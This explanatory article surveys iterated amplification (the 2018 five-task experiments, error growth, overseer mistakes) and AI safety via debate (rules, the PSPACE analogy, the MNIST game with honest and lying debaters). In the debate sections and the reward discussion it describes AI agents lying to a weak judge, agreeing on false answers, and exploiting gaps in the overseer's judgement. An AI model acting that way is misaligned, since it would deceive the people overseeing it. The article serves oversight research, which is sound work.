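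Inverse reinforcement learning also doesn't need a given reward. But for tasks beyond human ability, it would have to infer what H would prefer if H had unlimited memory and attention, and nobody ever observes such a preference. H′ only has to predict what H actually does, which the transcripts record.

The lack of an outside check could make training unstable. If X answers subquestions badly, its bad subanswers lead to bad final answers, and X then trains on those. In a comment on his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

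Another reader asked whether amplification was also grounded, since at some point the person has no agent left to consult. For permutations, it is. H finds squares and cubes by lookup alone, so the combined system gets them right whatever X does. If X matches the combined system exactly, X gets them right too, so both must be right about the fourth to seventh powers, and so on up to the 63rd. X therefore can't settle into a set of wrong answers that are consistent with each other. This argument requires every chain of subquestions to end in something H can answer correctly alone. If the subquestions can lead back to one another in a circle, X's answers might all agree and still be wrong.

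### Comparing two transit systems

The method also depends on what Christiano and colleagues call their key assumption, that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they perform better than one copy. They illustrate this with a comparison of two designs for a city's public transit system.

H might ask one copy of X which design is more useful, another which costs less, and a third what could go wrong with each. These questions are still large, so further copies could divide them again:

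- To compare usefulness, identify the routes and groups of passengers that each design serves well or badly, forecast how many people will travel, and estimate waiting times and delays.
- To compare costs, estimate construction, maintenance and disruption, and decide how to weigh costs now against costs later.
- To estimate construction costs, find similar projects, look up what they cost, and work out how this one differs.

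Many of the smallest pieces are factual, but others depend on values, such as what risks the city should accept or how much it should care about costs decades from now. H makes these judgements when combining the subanswers. X trains on the combined result, so it is supposed to learn what H values while it learns about transit.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the assumption is that a person can break any piece of the task into smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces. In the network security example, one of the smallest pieces is deciding whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

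The main evidence in the paper is that human organisations often achieve far more than individuals. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not allow work in parallel. They train only to answer the question they are given, so H need not deal with office politics or conflicting incentives. The collaboration can also be very inefficient, because X still has something to learn from even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

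Even a poor list of subquestions might therefore be enough. Christiano and colleagues expect a final copy of X that reads the subanswers to answer the original question better than a copy that has not seen them. This seems likely when the subanswers are mostly right, but misleading ones could make the final answer worse.

Distillation also has to preserve at least part of a small gain. According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast expert iteration learns depends on how far the expert is ahead of the current apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. The same applies here. If the combined system is 10% better than X and X captures half of the gain, X improves by 5%. If X loses more in copying than the combined system gained, it does not improve, even if the subquestions were sensible.

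The comparison with organisations is also imperfect. Colleagues share years of background knowledge and can interrupt each other when a question makes no sense, whereas a copy of X gets a subquestion, has access to the background material, and returns an answer. It was an open question in 2018 whether people could divide real problems under those conditions. The paper's experiments could not test this, because they used a hand-written program in place of H.

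### Reward as an alternative

Christiano and colleagues chose to train X with supervised learning, but the method did not require it. They suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead use the combined system to learn a reward function, then train X to maximise it with reinforcement learning.

For the transit problem, H and the copies of X would then judge designs that X proposed instead of producing one for X to copy, much as ALBA's amplified teachers rated the next agent's actions. X could come up with a design that the team would never have thought of, as long as the team could recognise its merits. X would also gain from any mistake in the team's judgement, for example by proposing a design with a kind of drawback that nobody thought to ask about. The 2018 experiments used only supervised learning, so they did not test how the loop behaves when X has that incentive.

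## The 2018 amplification experiments on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the supervised version of the training loop on five small problems from computer science, such as finding the shortest route through a network of points. A short program can solve each of them, but the researchers kept those solutions from the learner, X. It had to learn from a procedure that could split a question into smaller ones and answer only the smallest directly. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote of the direct solutions that "we pretend we don't know" them. The procedure stood in for a person who knows how to fit the pieces of a problem together but can't solve the whole.

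A hand-written program played the part of H. OpenAI explained that using a real person "introduces complications", and that tasks beyond human ability were too hard for a prototype.

### The five tasks

In each task, the context is a collection of facts, such as where a permutation sends each element. H can look up the answers to a few "primitive questions" and has to ask X every other question.

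| Task | Context at full size | Sample question | What H can look up | How H splits the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 items | What is σ¹³(x)? | σ(x) | Halve the power |
| Sequential assignments | A function f and 64 definitions, such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | The definition of x; the value of f(a, b) | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
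| Wildcard search | A value of 1 or −1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum of the values of all strings that match `0**1*0`? | The value of one string | Replace the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way arrows between them | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbour of x; whether an arrow leads from x to y | Find the first point on the way, then the distance from there |
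| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each tree | What is the label in x's tree? | A random neighbour of x; whether x and y are connected; the label of x, if it has one | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for the label in that point's tree |

Sequential assignments works like a small spreadsheet. The function f turns any two numbers from 1 to 8 into another number from 1 to 8. Suppose the context includes these definitions:

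$$a := 3 \qquad b := 5 \qquad c := f(a, b) \qquad d := f(c, a)$$

If the question is the value of *d*, H looks up its definition and asks X for the values of *c* and *a*. If X answers 2 and 3, H looks up f(2, 3) and gives the result. In the full-size task, the first eight variables are plain numbers, and each of the other 56 depends on two earlier variables picked at random, so the last few can depend on long chains of earlier variables.

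In wildcard search, an asterisk stands for either digit, so `0**1*0` matches eight strings. To find the sum of their values, H asks X about `00*1*0` and `01*1*0` and adds the answers. If X answers 2 and −1, H answers 1. Each additional asterisk doubles the number of matching strings, up to 64. In the smallest contexts, only eight of the 64 strings have a nonzero value.

Christiano and colleagues introduce union find as a search for the root of a tree, but the detailed version in their appendix uses labels instead of roots. One point in each tree has a label from 1 to 8, and X has to output that label when given any other point in the tree. To help with this, X is also trained to work out how far away the labelled point is and which points lie on the way to it.

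### How H finds a shortest path

The shortest-path task shows that H needs more than a simple rule for splitting questions. To find the distance from x to y, H goes through these steps:

1. H looks up whether an arrow leads straight from x to y. If so, the answer is 1.
2. If not, H asks X for the first point on the path from x to y. Call X's answer z.
3. H looks up whether an arrow leads from x to z. If not, X has made a mistake, and H gives the answer "?".
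4. If the arrow exists, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1.

X also has to learn to name the first point on the path, which H has no direct way to find. H gets a first candidate by asking X the same question. For a second, H chooses at random between asking X again and looking up a random neighbour of x. H then rejects any candidate that x has no arrow to. If both remain, H asks X how far each is from y and picks the closer one. (The paper has "from z" here, apparently a slip for y.) If neither remains, H answers with a random neighbour.

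Unlike the subquestions in permutation powering, the question about the first point is circular, because answering it involves asking it again. Wrong answers could therefore, in principle, support each other. If H only repeated X's suggestion, X could learn to answer with any neighbour of x, and nothing would correct it.

The random neighbour prevents this. Suppose X always suggests leaving x by a point that is six steps from y, although another neighbour is only two steps from y. Eventually H will draw that neighbour and choose it over X's suggestion. X then trains on the better answer, and the distance it gives from x to y falls from seven to three. X's answers stop changing only when, for every pair of points, no neighbour is closer to the target than the one X suggests. Every distance is then 1 for points joined by an arrow, and otherwise one more than the smallest distance from a neighbour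 to the target. Only the true distances meet these conditions, as long as a path exists and X copies H's answers exactly.

### The training set-up

The researchers trained a new Transformer from random weights for each task, using no English text. Most tasks had a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, and the model received each context as a set of up to 128 facts, each two to eight symbols long. Eight symbols, *a* to *h*, served as names. A pair of them identified one of 64 items, so an arrow from point *ab* to point *ch* became *abch*. Powers of a permutation were written in binary, but the other tasks had a separate symbol for every whole number, so the networks for those tasks had to learn that 8 is one more than 7.

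X used six layers to process the context and three more to answer questions about it. Because the questions shared a context, X could process it once and reuse the result for a whole batch of questions and for all of H's subquestions, which made training about ten times faster. H′ was also a Transformer, but it saw only the questions and answers in a transcript. Both networks could copy a symbol from their input instead of producing one from the vocabulary, which suits tasks where H mostly passes items from one question to the next.

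Each run began with contexts of size 8, for example a permutation of eight items. Whenever X answered at least 85% of its training questions correctly, the researchers raised the maximum size, up to 64. About half of the contexts in training had the current maximum size and the rest were smaller, down to 8, so X kept training on small cases. A network that learns from correct answers also needs a curriculum to master these tasks in a reasonable time, so the curriculum is not specific to amplification.

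An answer counts as "right" here if it matches the one that H′ and X produced together, since the training loop had no access to the true answers. X could therefore have moved on to larger problems by matching wrong answers. The researchers left out the questions whose answer was "?", because X can learn to predict that symbol without learning the task.

The running average of X's weights helped with stability. Some reinforcement learning systems use a similar safeguard, in which the network learns from targets computed by an older copy of itself.

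### Results

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the correct answers. They tested both versions on questions of which a third were size 8, a third were size 64 and a third were in between. On all five tasks, amplification reached about the same accuracy as training on the correct answers, with "at worst a modest slowdown".

According to OpenAI, the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, rather than to beat it. A network that is given the correct answers should learn faster than one that has to work them out. The researchers had chosen the main training settings in early supervised learning experiments, so they had not tuned those settings to favor amplification.

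Amplification required about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. To produce one training answer, the system had to call both X and H′ between three and ten times. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing it took roughly as long as learning from it. One machine produced answers while another trained X, so amplification and supervised learning took the same wall-clock time.

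Amplification needed far less information from outside, however. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification made the following numbers of calls to H:

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Union find and shortest path have the most complicated decompositions, which probably explains why H′ needed more examples of them. Even shortest path required several hundred times fewer calls to H than supervised learning required labels. X still trained on a very large number of questions. A run lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, and at full size each batch contained 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions about each. H′ and X generated the answers themselves.

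If H were a person who took five minutes per call, 24,000 calls would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, whereas 20 million answers at the same speed would take about 800 years. The saving would probably be smaller on realistic tasks, because these five have very regular decompositions.

X learned to give the right answers on all five tasks, which also partly addresses the worry that a system without an outside objective would be unstable. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of iterated amplification. He added that it describes one training method and leaves out much of Christiano's thinking.

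### How errors build up

In the earlier 13th-power example, X gave two answers that were each right 95% of the time, so both were right only about 90% of the time. X trains on such results, and H uses X's answers again at the next level.

To see how this could go over several levels, suppose X also makes a fresh mistake in copying a fraction ε of the answers at each level. H finds squares and cubes by lookup alone, so X gets those right with probability 1 − ε. Each higher level needs two answers from the level below, and X has to copy the result. The accuracy at level *d* is then:

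$$a_d = (1-\varepsilon)\,a_{d-1}^2 = (1-\varepsilon)^{2^d-1}$$

With this formula, a small difference in ε becomes a large one by the top level:

| Level | Powers | Accuracy if ε = 1% | Accuracy if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 73% | 96.9% |

In the experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. X trains on the low powers throughout, so ε can shrink before the errors on the highest powers have to be small. Each time the curriculum introduced larger permutations, accuracy dropped and then recovered.

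The formula is too pessimistic if errors tend to occur together. Some permutations may be hard for X, so that it gets both subquestions wrong or both right. In the extreme case, both answers are right 95% of the time instead of 90%. H can also catch some mistakes. In the shortest-path task, H checks that the point X suggests really is a neighbour, and "?" does less damage than a wrong number because H can recognise it. A transit planner who asks how many people will use a new tram line can't check the answer by looking something up.

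### Errors in the overseer

The program that played H never made a mistake, but a person would. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, describes a plan to study the effect of such mistakes. He planned to adapt the 2018 system to reinforcement learning, add failures to the overseer (the combined system that X learns from), and see when amplification raises or lowers the overall failure rate. Christiano paid for the work.

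Möhn wanted to know whether amplification needs a separate step to keep errors down. Christiano had proposed one, "reliability amplification", in 2016. Three copies of the agent discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. Suppose each copy goes wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and two good copies can always recognise each other's answers as good. The vote then fails only if at least two copies go wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The step uses three times as much computation and leaves less time for the question itself, so it would be useful to know whether training works without it.

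Christiano and Buck Shlegeris had released the code for the 2018 experiments without promising that it would run. William Saunders and Möhn got it working, and Möhn released their version publicly, announcing it in *Usable implementation of IDA available*. His first experiments used a very small model on easy tasks, still with supervised learning. X, the model being trained, became more reliable than its overseer.

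In the 2018 paper, X was always less accurate than the combined system. The results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. In the 2018 experiments, the overseer failed where X had not yet learned enough, and X had no way to become more accurate than the overseer. Random errors, by contrast, follow no pattern that X could learn. If the overseer gives a random wrong answer to one question in 20, the right answer is still by far the most common one for questions of that type, so a network that learns the general rule will ignore most of the errors.

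A person's mistakes are often not random. A planner who consistently underestimates construction costs will do so in nearly every transcript, and X will learn to underestimate them too. Möhn's result is therefore encouraging about slips and lapses of attention, but it is little evidence about biases, and it comes from a tiny model. Möhn reported that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes.

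Möhn published no further experiments on overseer failure before he left the field in March 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he writes that he had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funds then rejected his applications.

### What the tasks left out

Christiano and colleagues write that the results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn "messy real world decompositions". The hand-written H always splits the same type of question in the same way, but two people planning a transit system would probably ask different questions when comparing the same pair of designs, and one person might ask different questions on different days.

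Every task also had a known solution. The researchers needed this to measure X's accuracy with little effort, but it also made the test easier. The comparison runs showed that the network could learn to answer these questions in one call when it was trained on the correct answers. Amplification therefore only had to reach, without those answers, an ability that was within the network's capacity. For a task like designing a transit system, nobody knows whether one call to a network could replace the whole discussion.

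Even the full decompositions were fairly small at the sizes used in the experiments. The largest wildcard question covers 64 strings, so a program could look them all up and add the values in a fraction of a second. OpenAI's phrase "exponentially much effort" refers to how the work of piecing everything together grows, doubling with every asterisk. The experiments tested whether X can learn from one level of splitting at a time, but not whether it can do so when the full tree is too large for any computer.

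In July 2019, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller noted in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the 2018 paper was still the only one to implement the method. They also pointed out another simplification in the experiments, which was that each network learned a single type of problem and H split each problem into smaller ones of much the same kind. A path question, for example, led to more path questions. By contrast, an agent deciding between two transit systems would have to handle accounting, forecasting and judgements about fairness.

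### Multiplying large numbers

Evans and colleagues use multiplication to explain how the method works and where it can fail. They imagine a network M that can already add. M learns single-digit products and multiplication by ten from correct answers, and learns from demonstrations how to split larger products. It could then split 384 × 19 like this:

$$384 \times 19 = 300 \times 19 + 84 \times 19$$
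$$300 \times 19 = 300 \times 10 + 300 \times 9$$
$$84 \times 19 = 80 \times 19 + 4 \times 19$$

M could continue until only products it has learned directly remain, which would give the right answer but take many calls. With amplification, M first learns to give the smaller products, 5,700 and 1,596, in one call each. It adds them to get 7,296 and trains on that as the answer to 384 × 19. If this works, M eventually multiplies 79,332 by 2,927 in one call, and nobody ever has to expand the full tree.

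This can fail because the network is too simple. Evans and colleagues note that a small network of the most basic kind can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from many correct examples. Amplification generally makes learning harder, since M trains on its own answers, some of which are wrong.

It can also fail regardless of the network used. One call to a network of a given size performs a fixed amount of computation, but the tree of subquestions can grow exponentially. If every question splits into two, ten levels of splitting lead to 1,024 small questions and 30 levels lead to more than a billion. The network can answer the 30-level question in one call only if the problem has a shortcut that avoids working through all the small questions. A larger network can handle more levels, but each additional level doubles the work.

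For permutations, the length of the loop provides such a shortcut, and multiplication has one too. The method children learn at school needs only 20 single-digit products and some adding to compute 79,332 × 2,927. All five of the 2018 tasks have efficient solutions like these. A question about what a city should build may not have one, in which case X can at best approximate what the team would have concluded.

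Evans and colleagues do not think this rules the method out, because a rough approximation of an enormous tree can still be very useful. They cite AlphaZero, whose network condenses an exponentially large tree of possible games and plays impressively, though not perfectly. Errors may be a bigger problem for amplification, because it has no equivalent of a game's final score to correct them.

### Three proposed projects

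Christiano and colleagues used decomposition only to train X. Evans and colleagues suggested that where distillation loses too much, a system could keep splitting hard questions after training, just as AlphaZero searches before each move in a match. One of their three proposed projects would train a system to decide when this is worthwhile. The system would first answer in one call and estimate its confidence. If that was low, it would split the question and use several more calls to answer it. This works only if the network's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and networks at the time were often badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right.

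Another project would have applied amplification to school mathematics. Evans and colleagues give the following example:

$$g(y) = y - 2 \qquad f(x) = x \cdot g(x) + 3x^3$$

The task is to find the derivative of *f* at *x* = 1. A solver can first write *f* as a polynomial, 3x³ + x² − 2x, then differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and then substitute *x* = 1 to get 9. The three steps differ in kind, and each needs only the previous step's result. This resembles how a person breaks down a real question more than halving a power does.

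The project would have used a data set of problems written in a mix of English and mathematical notation, which Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019. A Transformer with 30 million parameters trained by ordinary supervised learning answered 76% of the questions correctly when they resembled its training questions, but only 50% when they were longer or involved larger numbers. Evans and colleagues hoped that splitting the harder problems into parts would narrow this gap. In a shorter post about the document, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, they took the Transformer's results as a sign that a similar model could learn to solve such problems by decomposition.

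The source of the decompositions was less clear. A program had generated the data set by combining simpler problems, so researchers might decompose the problems by running it in reverse, but the pieces might be too large or too small to help the learner. Human experts could split the problems instead, which would also work outside mathematics. But Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual methods would produce the most useful pieces, so researchers would first have to find out which pieces help and then train the experts to provide them.

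The remaining project was about program execution. A sorting program, for example, calls smaller procedures, which call smaller ones, until only basic operations remain. Other researchers had already trained networks to imitate these internal steps as well as the final output. Evans and colleagues wanted to use the steps as decompositions and train a network to give the output of a long computation in one call. They expected this to be difficult because a network only approximates a program, and usually does so less accurately on inputs unlike those in training.

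Evans and colleagues did not propose starting any of these projects from a pretrained language model, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February. They used the word "pre-trained" only for the network in the multiplication example, which they assumed could already add. Yet they thought amplification would probably have to handle sophisticated reasoning in natural language before it could help align advanced AI systems, and they knew of no published research that had tried it on such tasks. They were not working on the three projects and offered them to anyone who wanted to collaborate.

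## The 2018 debate paper: self-play and the MNIST image game

In amplification, a person has to split a question into parts and combine the answers. Irving and colleagues gave the person a smaller job in debate, where two agents look for flaws in each other's answers and the person only decides which agent won. The agents were supposed to train by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, but the debaters in the paper's one machine learning experiment were search programs that did not learn.

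### The rules of the game

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to choose the agent that "said the most useful true thing". The question might be whether to interview a job applicant, given a CV and links to past work. If the material is too long for the judge to read, the agents can show small parts of it, as long as they cannot fake them. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

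Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind.

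Neither agent lists everything relevant, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. Each statement answers the one before, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If Alice responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Changing her mind would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but in a debate we can draw conclusions about the whole tree from a single path only if both agents make their best case from the start.

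For the same reason, an agent can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. This suits a proof, where one false step invalidates the whole, better than a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that even an honest, well-calibrated debater will overrate some points by chance, and the opponent can pick the worst of them. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

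When a question is too hard to settle in the time available, an agent may say that it doesn't know. It then has to defend this against an opponent, who can win by showing that the question does have an answer. Otherwise, agents could answer every question by saying they don't know.

### How the debaters would train

One network plays both sides with the same weights, which keeps the two debaters about equally strong. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other could not refute. Reinforcement learning trains the network using the judge's verdict on the whole debate rather than verdicts on single statements.

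Because people would not have time to judge all the debates, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model can be less capable than the debaters and needs less data. Researchers can check the model by having a person judge the same debates. It saves human time as H′ does in amplification, and it similarly has to follow an argument in English roughly as a person would if the debates are in English.

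The debaters would start from random weights and improve together. A game between two untrained Go players still has a winner, but two untrained debaters would exchange meaningless strings of symbols, and a judge would have no grounds for preferring either. Competition can drive learning only once one agent sometimes produces a meaningful statement. The paper leaves open how agents would reach that point in natural language. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI called the language modelling of the time "insufficient for this task".

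The paper does not settle on a learning algorithm either. A reader who later tried to reconstruct one found two possibilities. The network could get a reward for each win and become more likely to repeat what it did. Alternatively, it could search through possible continuations of the debate before each statement, as AlphaGo Zero does with moves, and learn to predict the statement that the search favoured. The reader thought the paper pointed to search, but wasn't sure how to measure the distance between two sentences, which the network would need to do to learn from the search. The number of possible sentences is also practically unlimited, whereas a Go player chooses among at most 361 points.

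Irving and colleagues suggest a refinement in which each debater can read the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computed on earlier turns. The two then become something like a single agent competing with itself, and a deliberate lie is easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Training has to treat these numbers as fixed inputs, because otherwise it could adjust Alice's activations to make Bob argue badly.

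### The central claim and the PSPACE analogy

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can find such an equilibrium and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

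To support the claim, they draw an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A program H takes the judge's place. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, H can answer questions in the class P. If an agent may give H a piece of evidence *x* to check, the class grows to NP. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, Alice wins a question *q* when she has some *x* that survives every reply:

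$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and says 15 of them are at most 50 and 11 are larger. Bob says the 11 is wrong. Alice has to split that range again and give a count for each half, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and notice that 91 = 7 × 13. Alice does best to say 25 at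 the start, because Bob then has no false count to point to.

The result assumes that the judge never makes mistakes and that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call such arguments "analogies only". In the prime example, Bob has to know which count is false, and in general finding this out can take far more work than inventing the false count. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses part of this problem with protocols in which the agent arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even when its computing power is limited.

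A year after the debate paper, Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, guessed that a judge above a certain threshold of reasoning ability and morality could keep much stronger agents honest, while debate with a judge below it would get nowhere or end in disaster. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found something similar with current language models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved on consultancy, in which a single model argues its case without an opponent, when the judge, a weaker model, was above a capability threshold. The central claim is still in dispute. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, describe a basic tension in debate, which rewards models for persuading the judge even though what persuades may not be true.

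### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal. The image represents knowledge that the judge lacks, and each pixel represents a point in an argument. Debaters can't lie about a pixel's value, but they can choose to reveal misleading pixels.

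The judge was a small neural network. Before the debates, the researchers trained it on correctly labelled images, showing it only four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (points on the pen stroke rather than the black background) each time. It learned to name the digit correctly 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers then stopped training it, because training it during the debates would have required the correct labels, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has those.

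In the main version of the game, an honest debater claims the true digit and a liar commits in advance to a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels, and the debater whose digit the judge then scores higher wins. In one game the image was a 5 and the liar claimed a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank, and the judge chose 5.

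The researchers also tried a version where the liar does not commit to a digit and wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong. The results below are averaged over games where the honest debater moved first and games where the liar moved first.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
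| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For each image, the researchers played out all nine possible lies and counted only the one that worked best. The true digit therefore had to beat every alternative, just as it does when the judge names a digit from random pixels. This means the last column has no unfair advantage, even though choosing between two digits is normally easier than choosing among ten.

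Commitment made a large difference because a liar who hasn't committed to a digit can adapt. It might reveal pixels that suggest an 8, then switch to a 9 if the honest debater rules out the 8. With four pixels and no commitment, an honest debater who moved first won only 51.0% of games, hardly better than random pixels. Commitment raised this to 83.8%. Like the rule that Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, commitment leaves the honest debater with only one story to refute.

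In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 may be a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, which the honest debater could not reveal.

### Only the judge learned

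The MNIST debaters used a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, but without a network that learned from it. Before revealing each pixel, the program tried 10,000 possible continuations, and the judge scored the pixels at the end of each one. With no network to estimate which moves were promising, the search gave every nonzero pixel the same initial weight.

The search also had unlimited access to the judge. Nine possible lies, two orders of play and three runs of each game (to average out chance) make 54 games per image. At six moves per game and 10,000 continuations per move, that is more than three million calls to the judge for one image. No person could answer that many, so a debater with human judges would have to learn which arguments work from a limited number of verdicts, then apply this to new questions. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up models debaters "with no generalization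 error", meaning debaters that perform as well on new images as on familiar ones.

The experiment is therefore evidence that honesty usually wins with this judge when both sides play very well. It did not test whether a network can learn to debate. It also did not test whether debaters would choose honesty, because the researchers assigned the roles. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. By the same reasoning, an agent would learn to lie about the 11.1% of images on which the liar won the six-pixel game even after committing.

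A later version of the experiment raises doubts about how much the contest itself contributed. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells. When the judge was trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018, and the agents searched every line of play, debate led to the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than consultancy across six sets of images. But averaging the judge's scores over all possible choices of four cells, with no debaters, did nearly as well, and debate never beat it by as much as three points. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the other agent from using rare combinations of cells that fool the judge.

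When the judge instead trained on the cells that the agents chose, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy, and on MNIST both reached about 94%. The 2018 experiment compared debate only with a single random sample of a few pixels, a much easier baseline to beat. The results might still differ on tasks where random evidence is useless. According to the later study, random lines from a book rarely help answer a specific question about it.

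### Doubts about training

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on optimal play, although it had done well in Go, chess and other games. They describe a cycle that could arise in debate:

1. Both agents learn to be honest, and on the way they learn to point out lies.
2. With no lies left to point out, they forget how.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

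A possible remedy is to train the agents against opponents saved from earlier stages of training, so that they keep facing opponents who lie. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues say this remedy may not work and may not be necessary, and they expected debate to benefit from general progress on self-play. AlphaGo's example is only partly reassuring, because the rules of Go ensure that a player who forgets how to answer a bad move loses the next game, but the judge of a debate may believe a lie that the debater has forgotten how to expose.

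Even stable training will stop short of perfect play. "AI safety via debate" expresses the hope that debaters close to the optimum will sometimes miss an argument but not mislead the judge on purpose, and calls this "far from a solid argument". In the online discussion, a reader noted that if honesty is the best strategy, both agents will probably give the same answer, and asked what they would then debate. Irving replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter if both have given the same true answer. He was more concerned with what happens near that point, and whether agents might be drawn to agree on an answer that is slightly wrong.

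Using one network for both sides doesn't guarantee an even contest, because one side of a question can be much harder to argue. In Irving's example, Alice claims that there are no black swans and argues that Bob would have found one if there were. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is very capable, and the judge may not know whether he is. Another reader pointed out that Alice could lie about the result of a long computation she ran before the debate, because Bob would have no time to repeat it.

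Irving and colleagues also worried that debate could make agents weaker. A network may need more capacity to defend an answer than to produce it, and training debaters takes more computation than training a system that answers directly. If debate weakens agents or slows training too much, developers may choose a less safe method. Irving and colleagues reply that other methods also train extra networks and later discard them, such as the value networks in some kinds of reinforcement learning. They add that a strong model might look for objections to its own view anyway, because doing so is a good way to think. They also argue that answers nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use, in which case it would be worth waiting for a somewhat slower method.

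In a zero-sum debate, each agent gains by exposing the other's lies, which addresses the worry that training agents to be as convincing as possible also trains them to deceive. "AI safety via debate" argues that rewarding both agents when both are honest would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could check, so the two agents could earn the reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

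### Debate and amplification part by part

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they compare the two designs component by component. To do this, they split H′, amplification's model of the human expert, into a Questioner that asks subquestions and a Checker that combines the answers. The network X is the Answerer.

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
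|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Answerer, trained by supervised learning on the combined answers | One debater, trained by self-play |
| Probe the answer | Questioner, trained by supervised learning on people's subquestions | The other debater, trained by self-play |
| Decide the result | Checker, trained by supervised learning on people's conclusions | Judge, either a person or a model trained on people's verdicts |

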